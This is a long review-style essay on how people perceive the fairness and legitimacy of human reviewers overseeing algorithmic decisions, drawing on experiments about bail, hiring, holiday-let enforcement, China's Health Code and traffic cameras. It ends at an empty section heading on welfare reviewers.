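With the first kind of low involvement, quite possibly nobody read the housing-benefit applicant's file, while with the second, a caseworker read it quickly. People may care mostly about whether anyone reviewed the case, and object when possibly nobody did but not when the review was short. Yurrita and colleagues' bank loan scenario fits this account, because the employee saw only the low-confidence cases. The Mechanical Turk qualification fits it badly, because staff considered every case and perceived fairness still hardly rose.

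If people do think this way, review by the hurried caseworker with two hundred files to clear could be enough to make decisions seem legitimate. The caseworker handles every case, so the agency can truthfully tell each applicant that a person reviewed the decision.

Another possibility is that participants valued a second opinion. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach described the official's analysis in almost the same words in the thorough-review and human-only conditions. Adding an algorithm raised the fairness rating by 0.31 points, so human diligence can't be the only thing participants valued. This is clearest in the police results, where the officer alone and the machine alone each scored about 4.5, and the two together scored 5.02.

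Participants also expected thorough review to be the most accurate procedure, rating its accuracy at 5.2 out of 7, compared with 5.01 for occasional review. Holding expected accuracy constant reduced thorough review's lead in fairness by about 30 per cent, from 0.30 to 0.21 points. This is only a rough guide to people's reasons, because participants rated accuracy straight after fairness and may have made the two ratings agree. The court experiments also fit poorly with the second-opinion account, because a judge's brief glance did as well as a thorough review even though it is hardly a second analysis.

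Finally, people may assume that judges are careful. A judge described as brief might still get credit for training and independence that a case manager would not. The existing experiments can't separate the effect of the reviewer's job from the effect of the wording, because one had no judges and the other had only judges and arbitrators. Researchers could separate them with four versions of an experiment. Two would describe either a judge or a benefits caseworker as reviewing "always" or "sometimes", and the other two would describe the same reviewers as reviewing "thoroughly" or "briefly".

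### When people can compare procedures

The University of Exeter's *Human input boosts citizens’ acceptance of AI and perceptions of fairness* describes an experiment in which Horvath, James, Banducci and Beduschi asked 2,143 people in the UK whether they would prefer more or less AI in systems that process immigration visas and parking permits. Human involvement increased acceptance, so the amount of human input does affect how people choose between systems.

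But the system's cost and accuracy mattered more to participants. That ranking partly reflects the design, because a feature's estimated importance in such an experiment depends on the range of values researchers include. A large difference in cost, for example, would matter more than a small difference in staffing. Even so, the result is a reason not to expect people to react strongly to scrutiny just because they can see the alternatives.

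### Which part of the work the human does

How much of the work the human does may also matter less than which part. In May and June 2021, researchers asked 269 people in Lithuania what level of automation would give the fairest verdicts at four stages of a judge's work: gathering information, analysing it, choosing a decision and carrying it out. For gathering information, 40 per cent chose the middle of five levels. For each of the later stages, 17 to 21 per cent did, and a low level was the most common choice.

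As a group, respondents did not distinguish significantly between the three later stages, although legal professionals wanted less automation than others did in carrying out the decision. The researchers recruited through a legal news site, Facebook groups and personal contacts, and more than half of the respondents had some experience of court, so the percentages don't describe Lithuanians in general. The comparison between stages is more reliable because each respondent answered about all four. The question was which level of automation would produce fair verdicts, which is slightly different from whether the procedure itself is fair.

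Following these preferences would not have protected the housing-benefit applicant. The agency's software picked up the out-of-date payroll entry while gathering information, the stage that the Lithuanian respondents were most willing to automate. A caseworker who took over only the later stages would still have worked from a file that showed two jobs.

In the police, schools and refugee experiment, humans collected the information in every version. Even when the machine alone decided on school admissions, the board first interviewed the applicant. The "machine" procedure therefore included more human contact than a fully automated housing-benefit refusal. Full automation might score lower than 4.64, in which case the experiment understates the overall value of human involvement. But we can't tell from it whether people would give a reviewer credit for checking the data independently.

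### Discretion

Both research teams mainly varied how much scrutiny the reviewer applied. The reviewer lost the power to override the algorithm only in the version where the machine decided alone, which also removed the reviewer's analysis. Occasional review's small lead over the machine could therefore come from the power to override, the occasional analysis, or both. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach acknowledge that the human decision-maker, in every version that had one, could at least in theory reverse the algorithm.

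Two additional versions would separate the power to override a recommendation from the work of reading the file. In the first, an official could override any recommendation but would never look at a file, while in the second, an official would study every file but could only pass the recommendation on. If the second official scored higher, that would suggest people care more about whether someone reads the file than about whether that person can change the decision.

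People do not always want officials to have more discretion. They rated a police officer who was free to order searches no higher than an algorithm the officer could not overrule. The University of Exeter reports that people favoured using AI where they thought officials had too much discretion. Announcing that a reviewer may overrule the algorithm could therefore reassure people if they trust the reviewer, but worry them if they don't.

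### Override rates

Neither team varied the override rate or the accuracy of overrides, so whether override rates affect perceived legitimacy is untested. Participants in the police, schools and refugee experiment guessed how accurate each procedure was, but they had no record of what the reviewers had changed. Waldman and Martin stated how often their program was wrong, but not how often the professional overseeing it corrected an error.

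It isn't obvious which direction the response would take, because neither a low rate nor a high one is clearly good news.

An experiment could test this with the housing-benefit refusal and a short record of the agency's previous 1,000 cases. Four versions of the record would be enough to start.

| Reviewer's record | Wrong recommendations | Recommendations changed | Wrong decisions after review |
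|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything from a flawed algorithm | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Overrides a flawed algorithm accurately | 100 | 100 | 40 |
| Overrides a flawed algorithm at random | 100 | 100 | 180 |
| Approves everything from a perfect algorithm | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Some participants would see only how many recommendations each reviewer changed, and others would also see the errors. To the first group, the accurate and random reviewers would look identical. If people take overrides as a sign of care, this group should rate both above a reviewer who changes nothing. The second group should rate the accurate reviewer above the one who changes nothing, and the random reviewer below. If the two groups gave the same ratings, people would be responding to the reviewer's activity, whether or not it corrected anything.

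The experiment should also vary how long the reviewer spends on each file, independently of the override record. It should state the time, for example four seconds or twenty minutes, because "brief" is vague. Half the participants could judge one reviewer and half could compare two side by side, which would show whether participants in the court experiments were indifferent because they had nothing to compare.

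One further version should contain only the sentence "A caseworker made the final decision," which is closest to what an applicant would normally learn. In the experiments so far, researchers told participants how much the reviewer did, but an agency has little reason to disclose that its caseworkers usually follow the algorithm. If this version scored as well as the one describing twenty minutes of review, participants would be assuming, without evidence, that the caseworker had reviewed the case carefully.

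Such an experiment would need a large sample. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference as big as the one between thorough and occasional review, researchers would need about 300 people for each version. They would need more than 900 for each version if the difference were as small as the one between occasional review and the machine alone. The court experiments show that samples of several thousand are practical.

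## What do people think a human reviewer contributes?

People tend to expect a human to decide more accurately and thoroughly than an algorithm, and these expectations explain part of the human-AI fairness gap, but probably not all of it. In a large experiment on hiring, job seekers wanted a human involved even when the system made few mistakes, and their preference was stronger than correcting those mistakes would seem to justify. The main studies provide only hints about the other reasons, because researchers seldom asked participants about them directly.

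### What a reviewer might be for

Learning that a caseworker reviewed the decision to refuse her claim could reassure the housing-benefit applicant for several reasons. She may believe that the caseworker would catch the outdated payroll entry, or would consider that she left the second job to look after her father. She may hope for sympathy, or for someone she can persuade. She may want a person who can explain the decision, or who will face consequences if it is wrong. Or she may feel that a person's attention is a form of respect, whatever the result.

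Legal scholars have asked what human involvement is for, from the designer's point of view. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) summarises two of their answers, that it protects people's dignity and that it corrects machine error. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), a law review article, lists nine roles a human might have in an automated system. Four of these correspond to things the applicant might believe.

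| Belief about the reviewer | Closest role on the list | How the main studies treat it |
|---|---|---|
| Catches errors | Corrective | Measured |
| Weighs individual circumstances | Corrective | Measured only within broader questions |
| Shows empathy | Dignitary | Measured as goodwill |
| Can be persuaded | None | Partly measured |
| Can explain | Justificatory | Raised in interviews |
| Can be held to account | Accountability | Inferred |
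| Confers respect | Dignitary | Inferred |

The other five roles are to take over or stop the system in an emergency, to slow it down, to preserve jobs, to connect the system with its users, and to stand in as proof that somebody has done something about a problem. An applicant has little reason to think about most of these. But a reviewer can fill the last role just by being there, and the applicant may take the reviewer's presence as a sign that the other work has been done.

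Persuasion is missing from the list, perhaps because agencies want reviewers to respond to good evidence, while applicants with weak cases may hope to persuade them with something other than evidence.

### How much job seekers wanted a human

Most of the experiments so far asked people about decisions that affected somebody else. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) instead asked 1,919 US job seekers which of two hiring systems they would prefer to be evaluated by. Three quarters said an AI system had evaluated them before.

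Each person made eight such choices. The researchers showed the two systems side by side in a table and drew their features at random. The AI either decided alone, made suggestions to a human who decided, or screened applicants before a human decided among those who passed. The system wrongly rejected 10, 20 or 30 per cent of qualified applicants. Each of the other four features was present or absent: an explanation, an appeal to a human after rejection, the option of a human evaluation from the start, and an independent audit for bias.

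| Change to the system | Increase in the probability of choosing it |
|---|---|
| AI suggests, human decides (instead of AI alone) | 0.287 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 0.285 |
| AI screens first, human decides (instead of AI alone) | 0.257 |
| Appeal to a human | 0.156 |
| Human evaluation available from the start | 0.129 |
| Explanation | 0.128 |
| Independent bias audit | 0.068 |

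Taken together, the two arrangements with a human raised the probability by 0.272, which is statistically indistinguishable from the effect of cutting wrongful rejections by two thirds. These estimates imply that job seekers would split about evenly between two otherwise identical systems, one in which AI decides and wrongly rejects 10 per cent of qualified applicants, and one in which a human decides and wrongly rejects 30 per cent.

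This is a much stronger preference than the fairness ratings of bank loans and company decisions suggest, and it weakens the case that people care about a reviewer mainly when a public body decides. Wang and colleagues offer two reasons for the contrast with the bank loan experiment. Their respondents had to choose between systems, and they were told who made the decision rather than who supervised it. A side-by-side table also makes it hard to overlook that one system has a human and the other doesn't.

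The job seekers also rated whether an employer using AI in hiring has the right to decide this way, and the average was 2.85 out of 5. Their intention to apply to such employers was higher, at 3.24. People who chose human involvement more often did not give noticeably different ratings on either question (the correlations were 0.14 at most), though eight choices give only a rough measure of any one person's preference.

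### Do people value review because it corrects errors?

The hiring experiment was designed mainly to separate two reasons for wanting a human or an appeal. On the error-correction account, people want them to prevent or reverse mistakes. On the performance-independent account, people also value them for other reasons, such as what they imply about a person's standing. Some older evidence from psychology supports the second account. Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990) found that a chance to speak made a procedure seem fairer even when it came too late to change the decision.

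The two accounts predict different things when a system makes more mistakes. If an appeal is valuable because it reverses wrongful rejections, it should become more valuable as they become more common. An appeal that reverses half of them saves 5 qualified applicants in 100 when the error rate is 10 per cent and 15 in 100 when it is 30 per cent, so its value should triple. Since the average effect of an appeal was 0.156, the effect should have risen from about 0.08 to about 0.23.

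It didn't rise at all. The effect of an appeal changed by 0.001 between the lowest and highest error rates.

The researchers used an equivalence test to check whether the true change was small. An ordinary significance test couldn't establish this, because a noisy experiment can also produce a non-significant result. Before looking at the data, they decided that a change of up to 0.05 in either direction would be too small to matter. They would call a feature's value stable only if the whole 90 per cent confidence interval for the change fell within that range.

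| Feature | Change in its effect as errors rise from 10% to 30% | 90% confidence interval | Within the bound? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal | +0.001 | −0.020 to 0.022 | Yes |
| Human evaluation from the start | +0.005 | −0.016 to 0.026 | Yes |
| Explanation | +0.010 | −0.011 to 0.030 | Yes |
| Bias audit | +0.012 | −0.009 to 0.032 | Yes |
| Human involvement in the decision | −0.046 | −0.067 to −0.025 | No |

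Human involvement was the exception, but its effect changed in the opposite direction from what would be expected if people valued humans for correcting errors. The effect was 0.285 when the system wrongly rejected 10 per cent of qualified applicants, 0.289 at 20 per cent and 0.239 at 30 per cent. Taken at face value, these figures mean that people cared slightly less about having a human involved when the error rate was highest.

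Wang and colleagues decline to draw that conclusion, for two reasons. The effect was almost the same at 10 and 20 per cent, so it did not fall steadily. The fall is also no longer statistically significant (p = 0.21) in a logit model, which measures effects in odds instead of probabilities.

The choice of scale matters because people seldom chose a system with many errors, whoever decided. The published averages imply roughly the following figures:

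| Wrongful rejections | AI alone chosen | Human involved chosen | Odds with a human, relative to AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45% | 74% | 3.4 times |
| 20% | 31% | 59% | 3.3 times |
| 30% | 20% | 44% | 3.1 times |

On the odds scale, the value of human involvement was nearly the same at every error rate. The safest reading is that it did not grow as the error rate rose, though it may have shrunk slightly.

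Another calculation from the same data counts against the idea that people value human reviewers only for correcting errors. Cutting errors by 20 percentage points was worth 0.285, or about 0.014 per point. At that rate, eliminating wrongful rejections from a system with a 10 per cent wrongful rejection rate would be worth about 0.14. Human involvement in such a system was worth 0.285, about twice as much, and an appeal was worth 0.150, about the same as eliminating the errors.

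This assumes that people believed the error rates in the table and that they care as much about the last ten points of errors as about the others. They might care more about the last ten, since a system that never makes mistakes is appealing.

### Other reasons the value might not grow

Job seekers may not have thought about how the features would work together. A person comparing two columns of features could simply prefer the one with more good things in it. An appeal would then be worth the same amount in any system, even to someone who wanted it only to correct mistakes.

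Some of the other results also look like this kind of adding up. People valued the option of a human evaluation from the start almost equally whether or not a human was already involved in the decision (a difference of −0.0003). The option ought to be worth less when a human already decides, though Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt had predicted that it would be worth more, on the theory that a request means more when someone with authority can act on it. The two effects could have cancelled out, but a simpler explanation is that people noticed an attractive feature and gave it credit.

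Having a human involved was worth 0.287 when the AI only made suggestions and 0.257, about 90 per cent as much, when the AI screened applicants first. Yet when the AI screens first, the human never sees the people it rejects and so can't rescue any of them. That difference should be decisive for a qualified applicant worried about wrongful rejection by the AI. The preference for having the AI only make suggestions also didn't grow with the error rate.

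That could mean that people valued the human for something other than correction. Or they may not have worked out what screening implied, since the table's only description was "AI screens applicants first, human decides". The housing-benefit applicant could make the same mistake. If the agency's caseworkers saw only the claims that its software had passed, reading in a letter that "caseworkers make the final decision" might comfort her even though the software had rejected her claim and no caseworker had seen it.

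The error rate was also ambiguous. Respondents could read "wrongly rejects about 20% of qualified applicants" as the result of the whole process, including the human's decision. If they did, the number already included the human's corrections, and they had no reason to value the human more as it rose. Any preference for a human at the same error rate would have to come from something other than correcting errors. Appeals are the better test because they follow a rejection and so are less open to this problem.

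Wang and colleagues add two possible explanations. People may doubt that an appeal will work in an organisation whose system makes many mistakes, so they expect less from it as the need for it rises. Or they may take the offer of an appeal as a sign that the system makes fewer mistakes than its stated error rate suggests. In either case, people could want an appeal only for its results and still not value it more when the stated error rate is higher.

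The experiment therefore rules out a simple version of error correction, in which people multiply the number of mistakes by a fixed chance that a reviewer will fix each one. People may still care about getting mistakes fixed.

### Accuracy and thoroughness

Studies that ask people what they expect of a human decision-maker have found that accuracy matters. The best evidence comes from the second experiment in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*. Chen and colleagues recruited 5,086 Americans to read about a man who asked for bail after being caught with four pounds of marijuana in his car. Either a judge or an algorithm refused his request. Participants rated the algorithm's procedure 0.58 points less fair than the judge's on a seven-point scale.

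They also answered questions about four possible reasons for the difference: how often the decision-maker was correct, whether it considered all the relevant facts, whether it understood John's perspective, and whether John would feel that he had a good opportunity to make his arguments. The researchers then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect a particular belief explains. If people thought the algorithm less fair only because they thought it less accurate, people who gave the judge and the algorithm the same accuracy estimate would rate them equally fair.

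| Belief | Share of the fairness gap it accounts for |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 29.3% |
| Thoroughness (considered all relevant facts) | 27.3% |
| Understanding of John's perspective | 12.0% |
| Opportunity for John to voice his arguments | 2.0% |

Participants held these beliefs about accuracy even though they had read that both the judge and the algorithm could predict flight and further offences "to a very high degree of accuracy". Telling people that two decision-makers perform well evidently doesn't make them believe that the two perform equally well.

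The percentages rest on strong assumptions. Chen and colleagues could randomly assign the judge or the algorithm, but not participants' beliefs. Someone who disliked the idea of an algorithm deciding bail might have rated it unfair and then rated it less accurate too. The analysis adjusts for participants' trust in legal authorities, which could affect all of their answers, but it may miss other influences. The researchers acknowledge that they can't verify the main assumption.

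Each description said whether John had a hearing, and a hearing was equally likely with a judge and with an algorithm. The type of decision-maker therefore had little room to change people's beliefs about his chance to speak, which helps explain the low figure for voice. Having a hearing still raised the fairness rating by 0.29 points, about half the size of the gap. The increase was similar when John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words for the algorithm. A process that was easy to understand also raised the rating by about 0.30 points, again without a clear difference between judge and algorithm. So people value being heard and being able to follow a decision, whether a judge or an algorithm makes it.

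An earlier experiment by the same researchers is relevant to the belief that humans are better at weighing individual circumstances. It included a sentencing decision, which required judging the offender's character and whether he had acted under stress, and a dispute over a smudge on a camera lens. If people want humans mainly for moral or personal judgement, the gap should be larger for the sentence. It was larger, at about 0.56 points compared with 0.35 for the camera, but the difference was far from statistically significant (p = 0.38).

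These participants compared judges with algorithms, and none of them read about a human reviewing an algorithm's recommendation. Even so, the share of their preference explained by beliefs about accuracy was close to the 30 per cent that Hermstrüwer and Langenbach found when they compared thorough with occasional review. In both studies, these beliefs explained less than half of the preference.

This is consistent with the hiring experiment. Job seekers cared greatly about errors, and reducing the error rate from 30 to 10 per cent had among the largest effects. But the experiment did not find that demand for humans and appeals grew as errors increased. People could generally believe that humans make better decisions, much as Chen and colleagues' participants did, without adjusting that belief to the error rate in the table. Their preference for a human would then be the same at every stated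 error rate, and would still be partly about accuracy.

### Competence, goodwill and principles

Interviews let people give reasons the researcher did not anticipate. Yurrita and colleagues interviewed 21 people in Europe and North America who rent out their homes to tourists. The researchers described to them a system the city of Amsterdam had planned, in which an algorithm would help officials decide which reports of illegal holiday lets to investigate. The interviewees could plausibly face such a system.

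Eight of the 21 thought that officials could correct the algorithm's errors. One raised the same problem that the housing-benefit applicant had: "I know that databases can be outdated. There has to be someone checking." Eight also thought that officials would be willing to consider the nuances of a case. Six complained that an AI system couldn't consider context or let people argue their side. Only three mentioned empathy and politeness, and one of them wanted "a real person who is available to explain".

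The interviewees were mostly optimistic about the algorithm too. Thirteen praised its ability to process data, and several thought it was good for a first screening. They saw the official more as a check on the algorithm than as a replacement for it.

The researchers grouped the answers under three headings from a standard model of trustworthiness: ability (having the skills for the job), benevolence (goodwill towards the person affected) and integrity (keeping to acceptable principles). They then recruited 223 people online, each of whom read about one of two versions of the system. In one, the AI flagged a property and an official decided whether to send the owner a warning. In the other, the AI's output alone determined whether the warning went out.

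Participants rated the version with an official higher on ability, integrity and benevolence, although the researchers had not planned the integrity analysis in advance. The difference was largest for ability. Benevolence was rated −1.68 for the AI alone and −0.49 with the official, still below the midpoint of the scale, which ran from −3 to +3.

Ability and integrity also predicted how fair people thought the process was. With the other two ratings held constant, each extra point of ability was associated with a fairness rating 0.42 points higher, and each extra point of integrity with one 0.63 points higher. Benevolence had no significant effect of its own. This resembles the court result, in which understanding John's perspective mattered less than accuracy and thoroughness. People think a human is better disposed towards them, but this doesn't seem to be the main reason they think the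 process is fairer.

However, ability is broader than accuracy. The survey questions about ability covered both processing data and adapting to changing conditions. A high rating might mean that respondents expected the official to notice an error in a database, or that they expected the official to make an exception for an unusual case. Because the ratings don't separate these expectations, they offer only indirect support for the idea that people want someone to weigh individual circumstances.

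The analysis also can't separate the effects of perceived ability and integrity. Involving an official raised the fairness rating by about 1.25 points. When the researchers analysed the two separately, ability accounted for 1.40 points and integrity for 1.23. Two separate causes can't each explain the whole increase, so the ability and integrity ratings probably largely reflect one favourable impression.

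The 1.25-point gain is about 21 per cent of the length of the scale, three times the largest gain in the earlier experiments on perceived fairness. Yurrita and colleagues suggest that the official's role explains this, because the official made every decision, unlike the employee in their bank loan experiment. They also mention the difference in method, which could matter a great deal. Before they rated fairness, participants answered 17 questions about the decision-maker and explained their answers in writing. They had therefore spent several minutes thinking about whether an AI system could be competent, caring and principled, which someone who gets a letter from the city wouldn't have done.

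### Someone who can be persuaded

An applicant may also prefer a human reviewer because she thinks she is more likely to persuade one. Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023), in *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review*, propose that people want control over the process in order to get a favourable outcome, and that they see human reviewers as easier to influence than algorithmic ones.

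In an online study, people with a stronger desire for control over their lives had a stronger preference for human review. Interaction with the reviewer was also important, because it gave people influence and ensured that the reviewer understood them.

The relationship with desire for control fits the theory but doesn't prove it. People who like to be in control may also distrust algorithms for other reasons, or want a human because they expect to understand the process better. The finding about interaction is more direct evidence, but it combines two motives. Someone who wants to make sure the reviewer has understood the facts is asking for accuracy, while someone who wants to influence the reviewer may be asking for a favour.

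This motive would be hard to detect in the other experiments. In the court vignettes, John had already lost, and participants had no stake in whether he could persuade the judge. The job seekers were choosing for themselves, but their table didn't mention any conversation with the human. Lyons and colleagues' theory might explain some of the value that job seekers placed on human involvement at every error rate, since influence is useful to applicants whether or not the system is accurate, and especially to those an accurate system would reject.

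Even a little control may be enough to make people accept an algorithm. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in which people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even when the adjustments were too small to improve the forecasts much. However, those people were using the algorithm, not subject to its decisions.

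### Respect and accountability

Respect and accountability are plausible reasons for wanting a human reviewer, but the evidence for them here is mostly the preference for a human that remains after researchers account for other beliefs. In the hiring experiment, researchers didn't ask participants whether the human made the system more respectful or whether there would be someone to hold responsible. They acknowledge that concern for standing, concern for dignity and distrust of unaccountable systems would each produce the pattern they observed.

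There is some more direct evidence that people object to algorithms on these grounds. The hiring researchers cite studies by Binns and colleagues (2018) and Chun and colleagues (2024) in which people affected by algorithmic decisions judged them in terms such as dignity, and did not want a system to reduce them to a data point. That doesn't mean a reviewer would remove the objection, because a caseworker who looks only at the score also treats the applicant as a data point.

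*People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy* (Mok, Nanda and Anderson, 2023) found that people rated algorithmic assessments as less fair and trustworthy than identical ones by humans. This shows that the source of an assessment matters as well as its content. But it doesn't necessarily show that people care about respect, because they may expect humans to be right more often. That explanation is hard to rule out, since participants in the bail experiment doubted the algorithm's accuracy even after reading that it was very high.

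There is even less evidence that people think a human reviewer adds accountability. The closest concept in the holiday-rental study is integrity, but a person can believe that an official follows acceptable principles without believing that anyone would punish the official for a mistake. When interviewees talked about integrity, they mainly cared whether the decision rested on relevant facts and whether the data came from an acceptable source.

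Researchers could also help separate these motives by describing an official who studies every file but can't change the result. If people still thought the procedure fairer than full automation, correction could not be the reason, and attention or respect would be more likely. To test accountability, researchers could compare two reviewers who can change the result, only one of whom must answer for mistakes. If both made the procedure seem equally fair, people would probably not be relying on accountability.

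## Whom does a human reviewer fail to reassure?

A human reviewer does least to reassure people who expect officials to be prejudiced against them or to do favours for others. In a study of China's COVID-19 controls, officials' involvement made a mistaken quarantine decision seem less reasonable. The American evidence is milder, with distrust of officials mostly making people value human involvement less without making them prefer full automation. The clearest exception concerns the police.

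People can disagree about the same reviewer because the reviewer has discretion. A caseworker who can overrule the algorithm could notice that a housing-benefit applicant's payroll entry is outdated, but could also hold her accent or surname against her. An applicant with a cousin at the agency has good reason to want a caseworker involved. Someone whose family has had years of trouble with the same office may prefer software that at least treats identical files the same way.

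It also matters which decisions the reviewer can change. If the caseworker can only overturn refusals, a prejudiced caseworker can't leave the applicant worse off than the algorithm did. The applicant could still lose out to favouritism, because the caseworker might overturn other people's refusals but not hers. If the caseworker can also turn approvals into refusals, the applicant has to fear prejudice too. The experiments on hybrid procedures generally give the human the final say in both directions, so they can't show which power worries people.

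People object to favouritism, especially when another group benefits. In *The Perceived Fairness of Active Representation*, a survey experiment with US adults, respondents judged it unfair when a white police officer favoured a white citizen, largely because of the responses of Black and Hispanic participants. When a female teacher helped a female student, the objections came mainly from men.

### Quarantine by app in China

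China's Health Code was a phone app that decided whether people could move about during the pandemic. According to Human Rights Watch (2020), users entered their ID number, their symptoms and whether they had been with anyone carrying the virus, and the app showed a colour. Green meant they could go anywhere, yellow meant seven days of quarantine and red meant fourteen.

*Power in the Loop*, a paper presented at the American Sociological Association's meeting in August 2026, examined how people judged this system's quarantine decisions when they were confident that they themselves posed no risk. The researchers attributed each decision either to a big-data model alone or to an algorithmic process with officials involved. Respondents were less likely to call the decision reasonable when officials were involved.

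Ethnic minorities, women and people with rural household registration were more likely than others to see full automation as the more legitimate option. Communist Party members leaned towards human involvement. The researchers explain this by saying that the first three groups expect officials to discriminate against them, while Party members have connections that let them benefit from officials' flexibility. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers inferred it from which groups gave which answers.

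The published abstract gives no sample size or effect sizes, so officials' involvement might have lowered the ratings slightly or a great deal. Women and rural residents were more likely than other people to prefer automation, but that doesn't mean most of either group did.

The effect persisted after the researchers controlled for trust in local and central government, but this tells us little about its cause. If trusting and distrustful respondents were equally likely to see each version, controlling for trust would barely change the average difference, whatever caused it. A more informative test would be whether officials' involvement lowered the ratings more among people who trusted the government less.

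Respondents had a recent reason to fear officials' discretion. In June 2022, according to the political scientist Patricia Thornton, people in Zhengzhou reported irregular switching of their health codes, which confirmed suspicions that local authorities could use the app to stifle dissent. People online called unrestricted public power the country's biggest epidemic. One resident whose code officials had wrongly switched for three days filed a petition against the provincial health authority.

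The Zhengzhou case also shows that residents could not tell from the colour of their code whether data or an official had set it. Respondents who favoured full automation were therefore approving of a system without interference from officials, unlike the real Health Code.

### An official who lets a mistake stand

Authoritarian government may not explain all of the Chinese result. Respondents were judging a decision they believed to be wrong. A model acting alone would have made the mistake because of bad data or a bad rule, whereas officials who took part would have either missed it or let it stand. Similarly, the housing-benefit applicant might forgive software for using an old payroll entry but be much angrier with the caseworker who signed the decision.

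Waldman and Martin also found, in their American vignettes, that errors reduced the legitimacy of human decision-makers more than that of a computer program. They suggest that people may retain some trust in technology even when it errs. But the human decision-makers in the vignettes used no algorithm, so the difference doesn't show how people react to a reviewer who misses an algorithm's mistake.

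Yet oversight raised the program's legitimacy in the same study, the opposite of the Chinese result. Timing may explain the difference. The overseer could look like the remedy for errors already found, whereas the officials in the Health Code study had helped make the mistaken decision. So a reviewer might reassure people while they are judging a procedure in general, but aggravate them once they know a particular decision was wrong. Researchers could check this by presenting people in a democracy with the same kind of mistaken quarantine order.

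*Rule by Algorithm* (2026), a University of Cologne article on China, suggests another possibility. People recognise a law restricting travel as a political act they can challenge, whereas a change in a code's colour seems to be just data and science. On this view, mentioning officials reminds people that somebody made a choice, which makes them more critical even if they expect no prejudice.

Neither explanation easily accounts for the Party members, who should also mind an uncorrected mistake and notice a political choice. The subgroup results are therefore the study's best evidence that expectations about officials matter. One weakness is that Party members may be more careful than other people about criticising officials in a survey. If respondents in general were this cautious, their caution would work against the main result by making decisions involving officials look more acceptable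 than people really found them.

### Race and politics in American courts

In the 2026 court experiments by Chen and colleagues, a judge's review closed the gap in perceived fairness between human and AI decisions among White participants and among conservatives, but only narrowed it among Black liberals. A Tinbergen Institute summary of an earlier stage of the project reports that the gap was significantly smaller among Black participants to begin with.

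It may seem odd that the smaller gap was harder to close. But the two results measure different things, because only the closure of the gap depends on how people rate the hybrid court:

share of gap closed = (hybrid − algorithm) ÷ (human − algorithm)

The following ratings, invented for illustration, satisfy both findings.

| Participants | Human alone | Algorithm alone | Hybrid | Initial gap | Gap left | Share closed |
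|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 5.0 | 4.4 | 5.0 | 0.6 | 0 | 100% |
| Black liberal | 4.7 | 4.4 | 4.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 67% |

In this example, the judge's review adds 0.6 points for White participants and 0.2 for Black liberals, although Black liberals already cared less about automation. The published groups also differ slightly, since the earlier result is for all Black participants and the later one is only for Black liberals.

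Distrust of judges could explain the smaller initial gap, because people who doubt that a human court is fair see less advantage in having one. It less easily explains why some of the gap remained. A judge makes the final decision in both the human and hybrid courts, so anyone who rates the hybrid lower must object to something about adding the algorithm. They may think the algorithm has learned racial bias from past cases and that the judge won't correct it. If so, Black liberals doubted both the judge and the algorithm, and human review could only partly reassure them.

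These participants were Americans reading about imaginary cases, and another American study of judges found no comparable racial difference in legitimacy. Fine, Berthelot and Marsh (2025), in *Public Perceptions of Judges’ Use of AI Tools in Courtroom Decision-Making*, recruited 1,800 people, divided about equally between Black, Hispanic and White participants. Each read about a judge who relied on expertise alone, combined it with an AI tool, or relied entirely on the tool. On average, participants rated the judge who used expertise alone as slightly more legitimate (3.32 out of 5) than the judge who also consulted AI (3.24), and the judge who relied entirely on AI scored lowest (3.14).

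Black participants rated judges as more legitimate overall than White participants did (3.30 versus 3.21). Fine and colleagues interpret this as greater openness to AI-assisted judging, but the 3.30 also includes ratings of judges who used no AI. The effect of AI on legitimacy did not differ significantly between racial groups (p = 0.18). Ratings of procedural justice did show a racial pattern, but it varied between bail and sentencing. The study therefore gives little reason to think that Black Americans generally prefer more AI in court.

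### Police officers and red-light cameras

The American evidence that distrust can lead people to prefer a machine comes from policing. Miller and Keiser (2021), in *Representative Bureaucracy and Attitudes Toward Automated Decision Making*, used a fictional news story about a city that could either post a police officer at a dangerous junction or install a red-light camera. According to *Humans or Machines*, an early outline of the experiment, the two options cost the same in the story.

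The researchers varied only the photograph accompanying the story, which showed either two Black officers or two White ones. They recruited 394 people (116 Black and 278 White) through Mechanical Turk in December 2019. Université Laval's *Bureaucratie représentative et attitudes envers la prise de décision automatisée*, a digest of the study, reports that 43 per cent of Black respondents preferred the camera when the officers were Black and 59 per cent did when the officers were White. In a further comparison covering fairness and personal preference, the figures were 45 and 69 per cent. The photograph made no significant difference to White respondents' answers.

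If the Black respondents were divided evenly, about 58 saw each photograph. The first difference, 16 points, would then have a margin of error of about 18 points, so it could be due to chance even though the digest calls it significant. The second difference, 24 points, is less likely to be due to chance. The early outline included a control group with no photograph, but the digest mentions only the two versions. Without a control group, it isn't clear whether White officers made the camera more attractive, Black officers made it less attractive, or both.

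Among Black respondents who saw White officers, 36 per cent said the chance of being searched was one of their top two concerns in judging fairness, compared with 16 per cent of those who saw Black officers. Because a camera can't search a car, part of its appeal was that it removed a dangerous encounter. Software doesn't offer this benefit over a caseworker who reviews a file out of sight. Respondents also chose between an officer and a camera, with no option for an officer to check the camera's results.

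A larger survey fits the idea that people who expect prejudice want officials to have less discretion. Rutgers University's *Support for Traffic Cameras Increases* reports that, among 1,468 US adults, 78 per cent of those who agreed that racial profiling occurs supported traffic cameras. Among the 8 per cent who strongly approved of racial profiling, only 61 per cent did. These people were probably content for officers to use discretion, much as Party members were in China. But people with different opinions on profiling may also differ in their views on speeding, privacy or government.

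People may distrust human decision-makers outside policing too. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach cite a survey by Marcinkowski and colleagues (2020) in which students rated university admissions by an algorithm as fairer and less biased than admissions by a human committee.

### Welfare reviewers

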